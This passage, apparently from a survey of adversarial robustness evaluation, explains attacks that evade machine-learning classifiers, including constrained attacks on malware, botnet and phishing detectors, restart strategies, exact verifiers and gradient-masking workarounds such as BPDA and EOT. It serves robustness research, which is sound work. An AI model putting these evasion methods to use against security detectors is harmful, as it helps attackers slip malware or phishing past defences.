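A modified feature vector may not match any working app. Demontis and colleagues consider adding features generally safe, but warn that adding a large number may not always be feasible. Removing them is riskier, because a single mistake can stop the app from working. Features also depend on one another, and trying to hide one can introduce others that look more suspicious. A vector with one flip may therefore match no working app, even if one with three flips does. The number of flips is only a rough measure of difficulty,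 since one removal may take more work than ten additions.

The studies in this section mostly leave open whether the altered feature vectors correspond to working apps. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi assume an approximate way to turn vectors back into apps, but report success rates for vectors. Russu states that his attacks on random forests only simulate changes to the features. Al-Dujaili and colleagues assume that adding a function call preserves a program's behaviour, and do not report running the changed programs.

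Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy for images, but not for Android malware detectors. Some of the feature vectors that evade a detector may be impossible to build, so the detector may be more robust against real apps than measured. It may also be less robust, because an attacker can alter an app in ways that no limit on the number of flipped features describes, for instance by hiding code from a detector that never runs it.

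In one experiment, Demontis and colleagues tested real files. They processed about 1,500 malicious apps in seven different ways with a commercial tool that scrambles code to protect it from copying. With 1% of benign apps flagged, every detector's detection rate stayed at or above 90%. But the tool was not designed to evade Drebin, so the experiment does not show how many of the two-flip attacks an attacker could carry out on a working app.

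## Features tied together by rules: tabular data

One reason why an altered Android feature vector may match no working app is that its features depend on one another. In tables of loans, patients or network connections, people can often write such dependencies down as rules, and an attack can try to obey them. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, describe two attacks that do so. Their rules cover four kinds of restriction:

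- Some columns cannot change, such as those the lender controls.
- Each column has a lower and an upper bound.
- Each column has a type, such as whole number or category.
- Some columns must agree with others. A total, for instance, must equal the sum of its parts.

The box constraint handles the first two and rounding helps with the third. The fourth needs something new.

### A loan application

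One of their datasets, LCLD, contains loans from the American company Lending Club. The monthly instalment I depends on the loan amount L, the interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

Suppose an applicant asks for $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month, so the instalment is $332.14. A network rejects the application, and its rejection score rises with both the amount and the instalment. The attacker scales each feature by its range, $40,000 for the amount and $1,600 for the instalment, and may change each by at most 5% of that range.

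A signed step of 10% lowers the amount by $4,000 and the instalment by $160. Clipping to the budget reduces these changes to $2,000 and $80, so the amount becomes $8,000 and the instalment $252.14. Both values are within their bounds, but the instalment on an $8,000 loan with these terms should be $265.71. Clipping treats each feature separately, so it cannot restore a relation between two of them.

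The same step also breaks categories. If the one-hot features for "rents", "owns" and "has a mortgage" start at (1, 0, 0), they may end at (0.95, 0.05, 0.05), which does not describe any applicant. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran HopSkipJump, an image attack that needs no gradients, on a tree-based detector of network intrusions. The attack put values as high as 247,739 into columns that can hold only 0 or 1. It changed 81.8% of the detector's predictions, but only 42.9% when they converted its results to valid categories.

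### Constrained PGD: rules as penalties

Constrained PGD (C-PGD), a gradient attack by Simonetto and colleagues, turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows with the violation.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), with τ a tiny positive number |
| a = b | absolute difference between a and b |
| a is one of several listed values | distance from a to the nearest of them |
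| rule A and rule B | sum of the two penalties |
| rule A or rule B | smaller of the two penalties |

The attack takes signed steps that maximise the network's loss minus the sum of the penalties. In the loan example, the penalty is 13.57, and its gradient pushes the instalment up and the amount down. Only convex penalties enter the gradient. A repair function handles the remaining rules by correcting the features after each step.

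A penalty discourages violations but does not prevent them. If lowering the instalment by one unit raises the loss by 3 and the penalty by 1, the attack gains by breaking the rule further. Signed steps of a fixed size also tend to overshoot the exact value that an equality requires, just as they tend to overshoot the best value for a pixel.

Simonetto and colleagues tested C-PGD on LCLD, which has ten rules between features, and on CTU-13, a dataset of normal and botnet traffic with 756 features and 360 such rules. The table gives the share of inputs for which each attack met each condition. MoEvA2 is their evolutionary search.

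| Attack | LCLD: obeys the rules | LCLD: fools the network | LCLD: both | CTU-13: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, then a constraint solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% | 0% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% | 100% |

The solver looked for a valid record close to the one PGD had produced. It either found none within the budget or found one that the network classified correctly. Giving C-PGD four times as many iterations raised its success rate on LCLD only from 8.88% to 10.75%, and it never succeeded on CTU-13.

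Simonetto and colleagues blame the number of rules in CTU-13, because each rule adds its own gradient and these gradients can oppose one another. For example, if a total is too small for one rule and too large for another, the two penalties have slopes of −1 and +1 for that feature. The slopes cancel, even though changing several features together might satisfy both rules.

### Evolutionary search

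MoEvA2 uses the model's scores but no gradients. It starts with many copies of the original record, which satisfies every rule. In each generation, it creates new records by combining feature values from two existing ones and changing some at random. It compares records on three objectives: the score of the true class, the distance from the original and the total penalty. The search keeps a record if no other is at least as good on all three and better on one, then fills any remaining places with the next-best records.

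MoEvA2 takes many trials. On CTU-13, it succeeded on 12.92% of inputs after 100 generations and on all of them after 1,000. It also works on random forests, though less well, with success rates between 5.41% and 41.51% on four datasets.

Simonetto and colleagues also tried to defend models by adding rules with no useful gradient. They gave the network extra features, each of which had to equal 1 if exactly one of two chosen columns was at or above its average, and 0 otherwise. On LCLD, C-PGD's success rate fell from 9.85% to zero, while MoEvA2's fell only from 97.48% to 80.43%. But on CTU-13, the added rules stopped MoEvA2 completely.

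### The adaptive attack and its repair step

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, suspected that C-PGD's settings partly caused its poor results. Their new gradient attack, CAPGD, keeps the penalties but uses Auto-PGD's momentum and step-halving rule. It starts once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget. After each step, if a rule sets a feature equal to a formula, CAPGD overwrites that feature with the formula's value.

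In the loan example, this repair raises the instalment from $252.14 to $265.71, so the attacker keeps $66.43 of the $80 reduction. But a repair can reverse the effect of a step. Suppose the rejection score has a slope of −0.5 for the scaled amount and +1 for the scaled instalment. To lower the score, the gradient step raises the amount and lowers the instalment. The repair then makes the scaled instalment rise by 0.83 for each unit added to the scaled amount, so the score rises by −0.5 + 0.83 = 0.33 per unit instead of falling. Substituting the formula for the instalment into the score before computing the gradient would give the right direction.

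Some attacks already move dependent features together. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, describes one called FENCE, which updates the feature with the steepest slope along with the features that depend on it. Of the 19 gradient attacks in the review, 13 adapt methods developed for images.

The order of repair and projection matters too. Suppose the attack changes only the term of the original loan, from 36 to 60 months. The correct instalment is then $222.44, which is $109.70 below the original, but the budget allows a change of only $80. C-PGD's formula projects after the repair, which would raise the instalment to $252.14 and break the rule again. CAPGD repairs after projecting, so the record satisfies the rule but exceeds the budget, and the final check rejects it.

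Removing the repair raised robust accuracy on LCLD by 3.9 to 24.1 percentage points, depending on the network, but made almost no difference on the other datasets. Removing the adaptive step size weakened the attack more on those datasets, raising robust accuracy by up to 32.1 points on a medical dataset.

CAPGD was far stronger than C-PGD in these tests, by up to 81 points, but the setup put C-PGD at a disadvantage. Both ran for only ten iterations, whereas the 2021 experiments used 1,000. In a run this short, C-PGD's printed schedule starts with a step of a tenth of the budget and divides the step length by ten at every iteration. If each step has exactly the scheduled length, all ten steps add up to only about 11% of the budget.

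### Gradient first, then search

The combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD on every input and then runs MoEvA2 on the inputs where CAPGD fails. This saves time because MoEvA2 evaluates about 10,000 candidates per input (100 new records in each of 100 generations), while CAPGD computes about 20 gradients.

Simonetto and colleagues attacked five kinds of neural network for tabular data on four datasets. Besides LCLD and CTU-13, they used URL, a set of phishing and legitimate web addresses with 14 rules, and WIDS, records of intensive-care patients with 30 rules. An attack counted as successful only if the altered input fooled the network, obeyed every rule and stayed within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The table shows robust accuracy and running time for 10 of the 20 combinations of network and dataset.

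| Dataset and network | No attack | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA | CAPGD, time | MoEvA2, time | CAA, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% | 1 s | 75 s | 17 s |
| URL, STG | 93.3% | 72.6% | 58.2% | 58.0% | 2 s | 90 s | 73 s |
| LCLD, RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1 s | 50 s | 10 s |
| LCLD, VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 1 s | 49 s | 13 s |
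| LCLD, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 5 s | 124 s | 83 s |
| WIDS, TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 5 s | 77 s | 25 s |
| WIDS, RLN | 77.5% | 61.8% | 67.7% | 60.9% | 3 s | 52 s | 49 s |
| CTU-13, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 4 s | 107 s | 116 s |
| CTU-13, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7 s | 157 s | 182 s |
| CTU-13, STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 5 s | 105 s | 119 s |

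Excluding CTU-13, the gradient attack CAPGD beat the search attack MoEvA2 in 10 of 15 combinations and was always much faster. Each attack also succeeded on inputs where the other failed, so CAA, which combines them, was usually stronger than either.

CAPGD produced no valid evasions on CTU-13. Nonlinear rules are probably not the main obstacle, since most of the dataset's rules are linear and CAPGD worked well on LCLD, which has nonlinear ones. A gradient step changes many features at once and can break many of the 360 rules, and the penalties must then make the record valid again. MoEvA2 starts from valid records and can leave most of their values unchanged. More gradient iterations made no difference. With 1,000 generations of search, the robust accuracy of two networks fell to zero, but STG and TabTransformer still resisted the attack.

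*TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) later used CAA as the standard test for more than 200 models. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested it on TabPFNv2 and TabICL, transformers pretrained on synthetic tables that read labelled examples from the user's table for each prediction. On URL, CAPGD reduced TabICL's accuracy from 96.7% to 82.9%, and CAA reduced it to 20.2%. CAPGD had reduced TabTransformer's accuracy to 10.9% under the same 14 rules, so a large gap between gradient and search attacks can also come from the model.

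### Other ways to restore the rules

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) had more success with a solver. Its gradient attack scales each step to the feature's range and rounds features that must be whole numbers. For a categorical feature, it adds up each value's gradients over all iterations and picks the value with the largest total. The solver then changes as few features as possible to make the input obey the rules again. The table shows the share of inputs that fooled a standard neural network and obeyed the rules.

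| Dataset | PGD, then solver | C-PGD | MoEvA2 | CaFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages, 10 features | 2.3% | 3.4% | 43.5% | 67.0% |
| Bank marketing, 11 features | 14.1% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 28.4% |
| Personal income, 13 features | 8.5% | 25.4% | 20.5% | 32.5% |

On the phishing data, the gradient stage alone fooled the network on 99.8% of inputs, but only 19.3% also obeyed the rules. The solver made many more records valid but undid some of the evasions. These results suggest that the earlier failures came more from how the attacks enforced the rules than from their use of gradients. But the tables were small, and Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test CAPGD or CAA. Their software finds the rules automatically, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of possible comparisons. Djilani and colleagues judged CaFA unusable on their datasets for this reason.

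Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, replace the solver with a diffusion model, a network that turns noisy records into realistic ones. Their attack alternates PGD steps with refinement by this model and needs differentiable rules. On LCLD its average rule violation was 1.8, compared with 14.3 for C-PGD and 157.8 for CAPGD. Robust accuracy was 39.8%, compared with 51.4% for C-PGD and 30.8% for CAPGD. The paper reports the two measures separately, so it is unclear which attack produced the most records that both evaded the network and obeyed the rules.

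Success also depends on how complete the rules are. When Ben-Tov and colleagues improved the rules for the bank data, CaFA's success rate fell from about 78% to about 30%. They also tried to build real web pages from the altered features of 11 phishing sites, and at best, about 55% of the sites evaded the detector. Enforcing the automatically found rules worked no better than changing as few features as possible, because the software had missed subtler relations, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of link.

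## Random restarts and the distance from the true optimum

A restart gives a solver stuck at a local optimum another chance, but it takes as many queries as the previous run, so it matters how often restarts find a better optimum. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the ℓ∞ budget around each of five test images. They continued each run until the loss levelled off.

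For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers, but the final points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region. Between two final points, the loss dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point.

This agreement does not show that any run found the highest possible loss. Mądry and colleagues concede that isolated maxima with much higher losses may exist. Each maximum has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the solver reaches it. If a basin fills less than about 0.003% of the allowed region, 100,000 random starts have more than a 5% chance of missing it. Basins can easily be that small in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a box 99% as wide as the allowed region along each of them fills only about 4 × 10^(−14) of the region's volume.

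Any weakness in the loss or its gradients also affects every run. For example, if the gradient vanishes everywhere, all runs end with nearly the same loss because none has moved.

### The arithmetic of restarts

If one random start succeeds with probability p, then R independent starts all fail with probability

(1 − p)^R.

If each independent random start succeeds with probability p, all R starts fail with probability (1 − p)^R. For p = 0.2 and R = 10, this is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A 99% chance of at least one success takes 21 starts when p = 0.2 and 4,603 when p = 0.001.

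Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, explain that for a uniformly random start, p is the share of the allowed region that lies in the basin of some successful change. This share differs from image to image, so putting a test set's average p into the formula gives the wrong answer.

Suppose p is 0.4 for half the images and zero for the rest. The average is 0.2, but after ten starts the attack has still failed on 50.3% of the images, compared with 11% if p were 0.2 for every image. The results of different starts are correlated across the test set because a failed first start suggests that the image is hard, which makes the next start more likely to fail too. Using the average p always makes restarts look at least as effective as they are. Starts can also be correlated because of how the attacker chooses them. For instance,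 SecML's opposite-class start is the same point every time.

Many restarts can expose weaknesses that one long run misses. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, a 2019 paper on adversarial training, a CIFAR-10 network had 57.2% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD without restarts. An outside evaluator measured 52.9% with 1,000 restarts, but on only 1,000 images, so that figure has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

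For a fixed number of queries, more restarts also mean shorter runs. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* reports almost the same success rate for five runs of 100 steps as for one run of 500. This may not hold for PGD, because the conjugate gradient attack explores more widely than PGD within a single run.

A minimum-distance attack can use its earlier results to choose the next start. The FAB attack (*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, 2019) restarts from a random point half as far from the original input as the closest adversarial example found so far.

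### Starts that spread the outputs

Random noise gives starting points with different pixels, but the network may assign them nearly identical scores. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, propose output-diversified initialisation, which spreads the starts according to the network's scores:

1. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class.
2. Take two signed gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the class scores, projecting after each step.
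3. Run the ordinary attack from there, and draw new weights for the next restart.

With weights of −0.9 for "cup", 0.2 for "bowl" and 0.7 for "vase", the first two steps mainly lower the cup's score and raise the vase's. Another random draw of weights might raise the bowl's score most.

On a defended CIFAR-10 network, the score vectors of two starting points were on average 6.41 apart with this method and 0.38 apart with uniform noise. Ordinary PGD steps gave only 0.43, so the spread came from the random weights.

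*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) argues that choosing weights at random still doesn't account for which directions work against a particular model. Its analysis of successful attacks on 11 models suggests that this slows the evaluation.

### One run per rival class

Another approach is to give each restart a different target class. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, call this MultiTargeted. Each run minimises the true class's score minus that of one other class, and the attack succeeds if any run produces a wrong label.

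This can help even against a linear classifier. With several rivals, the usual objective J is the lowest of several linear functions and can have local minima. Suppose the attacker can change one feature of a cup by δ, between −1 and 1. The cup's lead over "bowl" is 1.2 − δ, and its lead over "vase" is 1.2 + 1.5δ. J is the smaller of these two leads.

The attack targets the bowl if it starts with δ above zero, and it ends at δ = 1, where the cup still leads by 0.2. If it starts below zero, it targets the vase and succeeds at δ = −1. At least one of two random starts therefore succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. Running the attack once for each rival always finds a success, because the run for "vase" moves towards −1 from any starting point.

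Gowal and colleagues prove that one run per rival class always finds the optimum if the allowed region is convex and the network is linear within it. They also simulated a million random linear classifiers. With three classes and two random starts, ordinary PGD succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs where evasion was possible. This fell to 92.39% when only one of the two rival classes could be reached. That may often be the case for defended networks, since a good defence leaves few rival classes that an attacker can reach.

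### Gains at equal cost

Both papers attacked the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which Mądry and colleagues had trained. The table gives robust accuracy under the new method and under PGD from uniform random starts, with the same number of steps for each. TRADES is another form of adversarial training.

| Method and network | Uniform starts | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Output-diversified starts, MNIST | 90.31% | 90.21% |
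| Output-diversified starts, CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| Output-diversified starts, ImageNet | 43.5% | 42.3% |
| One run per rival, MNIST | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| One run per rival, CIFAR-10 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| One run per rival, CIFAR-10 with TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% |

The gains look small, but achieving them without output-diversified starts takes many more steps. On CIFAR-10, Tashiro and colleagues used 400 steps, split into 20 starts of 20 steps each. In experiments by Gowal and colleagues, ordinary PGD needed 180,000 steps to reach about the same accuracy. With 3,000 steps, output-diversified starts lowered accuracy to 44.00%, slightly below the result for one run per rival class after 180,000 steps. The second comparison probably overstates the saving, because the effect of one run per rival class levels off as steps and restarts increase.

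Gowal and colleagues found that extra restarts barely helped ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10. Targeting each of the nine other classes once was more effective than hundreds of ordinary restarts. On MNIST, ordinary PGD did better. They attribute this to the MNIST network's irregular behaviour around each image, which makes many starts with one objective more useful than a few starts with each of nine. Their explanation is supported by results on a smaller MNIST network, which behaved more linearly and was attacked more effectively with one run per target class.

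The choice of attack also changed a comparison between defences. When attacked with ordinary PGD, an ImageNet network with denoising layers looked more robust than a standard network with the same training, but the two were about equally robust when the attack made one run per rival class.

These results broadly support Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that other gradient attacks would not find much higher losses. Their CIFAR-10 network had 45.21% accuracy under ten restarts of 20 steps, and the strongest attack here lowered that by only 1.2 points. But all these attacks follow gradients, so they could have missed the same input changes that would have fooled the network.

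### How an exact solver works

An exact solver finds the smallest successful change or proves that none exists within the budget. Most such solvers require networks built from piecewise-linear parts, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a neuron that outputs max(0, s) for an input s. Fixing which neurons are on and which are off makes the network linear and the attack easy to solve. The full problem is hard because there are so many possible on/off patterns.

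Tjeng and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer linear programme, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. If a neuron's input can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, they add a variable a for that neuron and require

y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ s − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal s. A neuron that stays on or stays off throughout the allowed region doesn't need this variable. The solver's running time is exponential in the number of remaining "unstable" neurons, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

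A large network can therefore be manageable if few of its neurons are unstable. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested has 107,496 ReLUs, but on average only 1,906 were unstable. The solver ran out of time on 0.31% of the images.

### How far gradient attacks fall short

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared the Carlini–Wagner attack with Reluplex, an exact solver. They tested two small MNIST networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially, on ten images, targeting each of the nine wrong classes for every image. Starting from the attack's result, they used Reluplex in a binary search for the smallest distance to an adversarial example.

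Under ℓ∞, the exact solver finished 38 of the 90 cases on the ordinary network and 81 on the defended one. In both sets, the exact solution improved on the attack's distance by an average of 11.6%. Under ℓ1, the improvement on the defended network averaged 6.3% over 64 finished cases. These averages exclude the unfinished cases, where the gap may be different.

In many cases, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. Carlini and colleagues found that the gradient had initially led away from the true minimum. When they moved the starting point slightly towards it, gradient descent found it, but random moves helped little. An image with a poor result for one target class often had poor results for the others too, so running the attack separately for each class does not give independent chances of success.

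Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on robust accuracy using all 10,000 MNIST test images. The table covers four networks with the same architecture, each trained to resist a different ℓ∞ budget. The last column is the share of evadable images that PGD missed, excluding images the network misclassified without an attack.

| Budget | No attack | PGD | Exact solver | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
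| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |

PGD overestimated the last network's robust accuracy by almost 10 percentage points. In a separate test with one random start per image, PGD was most likely to fail when the smallest successful change was close to the budget. Successful changes then tend to fill only a small part of the allowed region, so few starting points lead to them. Tjeng and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by training a network whose smallest successful changes lie just inside the budget. The network would look robust under PGD but remain easy to evade in principle.

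A larger study, *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023), found much smaller errors in distance. Marro and Lombardi ran six attacks, plus random noise, against nine small networks per dataset, using about 2,200 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they kept the successful change with the smallest ℓ∞ distance. That distance was on average 4.09% above the true minimum on MNIST and 2.21% above it on CIFAR-10.

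Using several attacks probably helped. Accepting any wrong label probably helped too, because the attack needed to find only one nearby rival class. But Marro and Lombardi excluded the cases their solver could not settle, 11.95% on MNIST and 16.30% on CIFAR-10. The most accurate CIFAR-10 network classified only 55.81% of images correctly without an attack, so the results may not carry over to stronger models.

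A small error in distance can cause a large error in robust accuracy if many images have a true minimum distance just below the budget. For example, if an attack overestimates every distance by 4%, then at a budget of 0.1 it fails on every image whose true minimum lies between about 0.096 and 0.1.

### Recent comparisons with verifiers

Later verifiers can also check sparse attacks. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) ran σ-zero first, then tried to prove that the remaining images were robust. Its verifier divides the possible sets of changed pixels into groups and computes a lower bound on the true class's lead for each group. If the bound is positive, the whole group is safe. Otherwise, the verifier splits the group further and finally passes the hardest cases to an exact solver.

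The test with a four-pixel budget covered 11 networks for handwritten digits and clothing images, which correctly classified 1,058 inputs in total. σ-zero found successful changes for 209 of these, and the verifier proved 839 of the other 849 robust. The attack therefore missed at most ten of at most 219 evadable inputs, or under 5%. With five pixels, the verifier left 99 of 740 inputs unresolved, so the bound on missed inputs is much weaker.

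Gradient attacks can do far worse on networks designed to defeat them. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes 26 networks with planted successful changes. In 22 of them, at least seven of these changes escaped every strong attack in the tests. The planted changes tend to lie very close to the decision boundary. The benchmark is meant to catch faulty verifiers, since a verifier that declares one of the benchmark's inputs robust probably has a bug. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that organisers included a version of the benchmark in that year's competition.

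Even a correct proof may not apply to the program that runs the network, because rounding and the order of operations can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) demonstrates this with a specially built network that classifies 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit. Scale is another obstacle, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a large gap between the networks that verifiers can fully check and most of those in practical use.

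### Global optimisation methods

Global optimisation methods search widely for the best solution, often without gradients, but they usually cannot prove that they have found it. In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) first ran a simple local search many times on each image. The search changes random pixel values until the classifier mislabels the image, then shrinks each change as far as it can. Different runs ended with different changes, and for many images the objective values differed too.

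Zarzecki and Arabas conclude that the problem has many local optima. That is plausible, but their varied results do not prove that gradient attacks would get stuck at the points where their search stopped. The search stops adding changes at the first wrong label and then shrinks them one at a time, so it can end at a point that a gradient step would still improve.

Zarzecki and Arabas then tested seven global methods, including evolutionary algorithms, with up to 500 rounds of 500 candidates each. On CIFAR-10, most methods changed more than half of the labels at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, but almost none at 0.01. At that smallest budget, with no penalty on distance, differential evolution succeeded in 2.60% of cases, each time with its first candidate, so those successes came from the random starting noise rather than the search. They did not run a gradient attack on the same networks, so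 their results do not show whether global search gets any closer to the true optimum than gradient attacks do.

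## When the attack fails and the model looks robust

A gradient attack can get stuck at a local minimum even when every gradient it computes is correct. Some defences cause a different failure, called gradient masking, in which the computed gradients are missing, zero or random and no longer describe the objective. The model may be as easy to fool as before, but an attack that follows these gradients can't find the changes that fool it.

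Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from the way a defence is built. They describe three causes:

- **Shattered gradients.** The defence contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or a numerical problem like the saturated sigmoid that stalled the 2013 attack.
- **Stochastic gradients.** The network or its input changes at random, so each computation gives a different gradient.
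- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence repeats a computation many times, and the slopes multiply to almost nothing or to huge numbers.

A detector might round its only feature x to the nearest 0.1, giving u, and compute the score 0.5 − u. Any x above 0.55 evades it. But a tiny change to x almost never changes u, so the gradient is zero and an attack that starts at 0 doesn't move.

Restarts, the usual fix for a local minimum, don't help when the gradient is zero, because it is zero at the new starting point too. A run then succeeds only if its random start already evades the detector. That can easily happen with one feature, but it is far less likely with the thousands of values in an image. If the gradients are random instead, each restart produces another random walk.

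### Repairing the gradient

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for defences that contain a step with no useful derivative. The attack runs the real defence on the forward pass but replaces that step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If the step's output is roughly equal to its input, as with rounding, the approximation can be the identity function, whose slope is 1. In the example, this gives the score a slope of −1, and six attack steps of 0.1 take x to 0.6, where the score is −0.1.

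BPDA computes slightly wrong directions, so it often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. Using the stand-in on both passes worked much less well or not at all.

Against random defences, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose a feature's slope is normally distributed across draws, with mean −1 and standard deviation 5. A single draw has the wrong sign 42% of the time. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 and the chance of a wrong sign to about 2%, but each step then takes 200 queries.

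Some defences run an optimisation loop that moves each image onto a set of realistic images before classifying it. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among images that the loop leaves unchanged. To do this, the attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function that produces such images, and takes gradient steps on z.

### Nine defences from 2018

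Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference whose developers had reported robustness against fully informed attackers without proving it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the other three. The remaining two defences used adversarial training, and one of them, Mądry and colleagues' method, kept 47% accuracy.

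The paper also lists five warning signs of masking:

- A single gradient step fools more images than many steps do.
- An attack without the model's gradients does better than one with them.
- Some images survive even when the attack can change them without limit.
- Random sampling finds successful changes where a gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget barely raises the success rate.

Each of these signs would be impossible or very unlikely with a solver that worked well. As with the Android detectors, a perfect solver with no limit on the change would always succeed. But masking can occur without any of these signs.

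### Thirteen defences from 2020

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to substantially lower the accuracy of all 13 defences they re-examined from three leading conferences. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

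One of the 13, k-winners-take-all, is designed to mask gradients. Each layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the scores jump and the slope at one point is a poor guide to nearby points. This probably explains why random search beat the gradient attacks on such a network in the earlier ℓ1 tests.

In five of the 13 cases, Tramèr and colleagues point to an inconsistent loss, where a higher loss does not always mean a stronger attack, so even a perfect optimiser can fail. The earlier example, with a failed and a successful version of one image, showed that cross-entropy can have this problem. For defences that detect altered images, an effective alternative was to make the attacked image's features in an inner layer of the network match those of a real image from another class.

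Weak attacks also damaged some of the defences themselves. Several teams had combined their method with adversarial training but generated the training examples with an attack that often failed. Many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked against all 13 defences.

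### Six indicators of attack failure

Diagnosing a failed attack is easier to automate than designing a better one. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes six automatic checks, each with a suggested remedy.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a smooth stand-in, or the scores before a saturated output |
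| 2. Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the input | Average over random draws |
| 3. Silent success | The final point fails, but an earlier one fooled the model | Return the best point |
| 4. Incomplete optimisation | The best loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Take more steps or change their length |
| 5. Transfer failure | The changed input fools the surrogate but not the real model | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
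| 6. Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no budget | Change the loss |

The evaluator checks the first two indicators on a few inputs before running the attack. In the experiments, Indicator 2 measured an average variation of 41% and 100% for two noisy defences and about 3% or less for the other models, so any threshold between 10% and 30% would have separated the noisy defences from the other models.

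Indicator 3 detects a programming error that also affects the 2013 algorithm. Pintor and colleagues found the same error in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, four popular attack libraries.

Indicator 4 divides the recent improvement in the best loss by the improvement over the whole run, and its threshold is 1%. If the best loss has fallen from 3 to 1, and 0.1 of that drop came in the last ten steps, the ratio is 5% and the attack should continue.

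Indicator 5 applies when an evaluator removes an awkward component, attacks the rest of the model and then tests the result on the complete system. If the attack still fails and the evaluator finds no cause using Indicators 3 to 5, they remove the budget and check Indicator 6.

### Seven defences under repaired attacks

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original tests of seven defences on 100 images each, then applied the remedies. The table also shows Auto-PGD with two losses, cross-entropy and the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR).

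| Defence | Indicators triggered by the original attack | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 1, 6 | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
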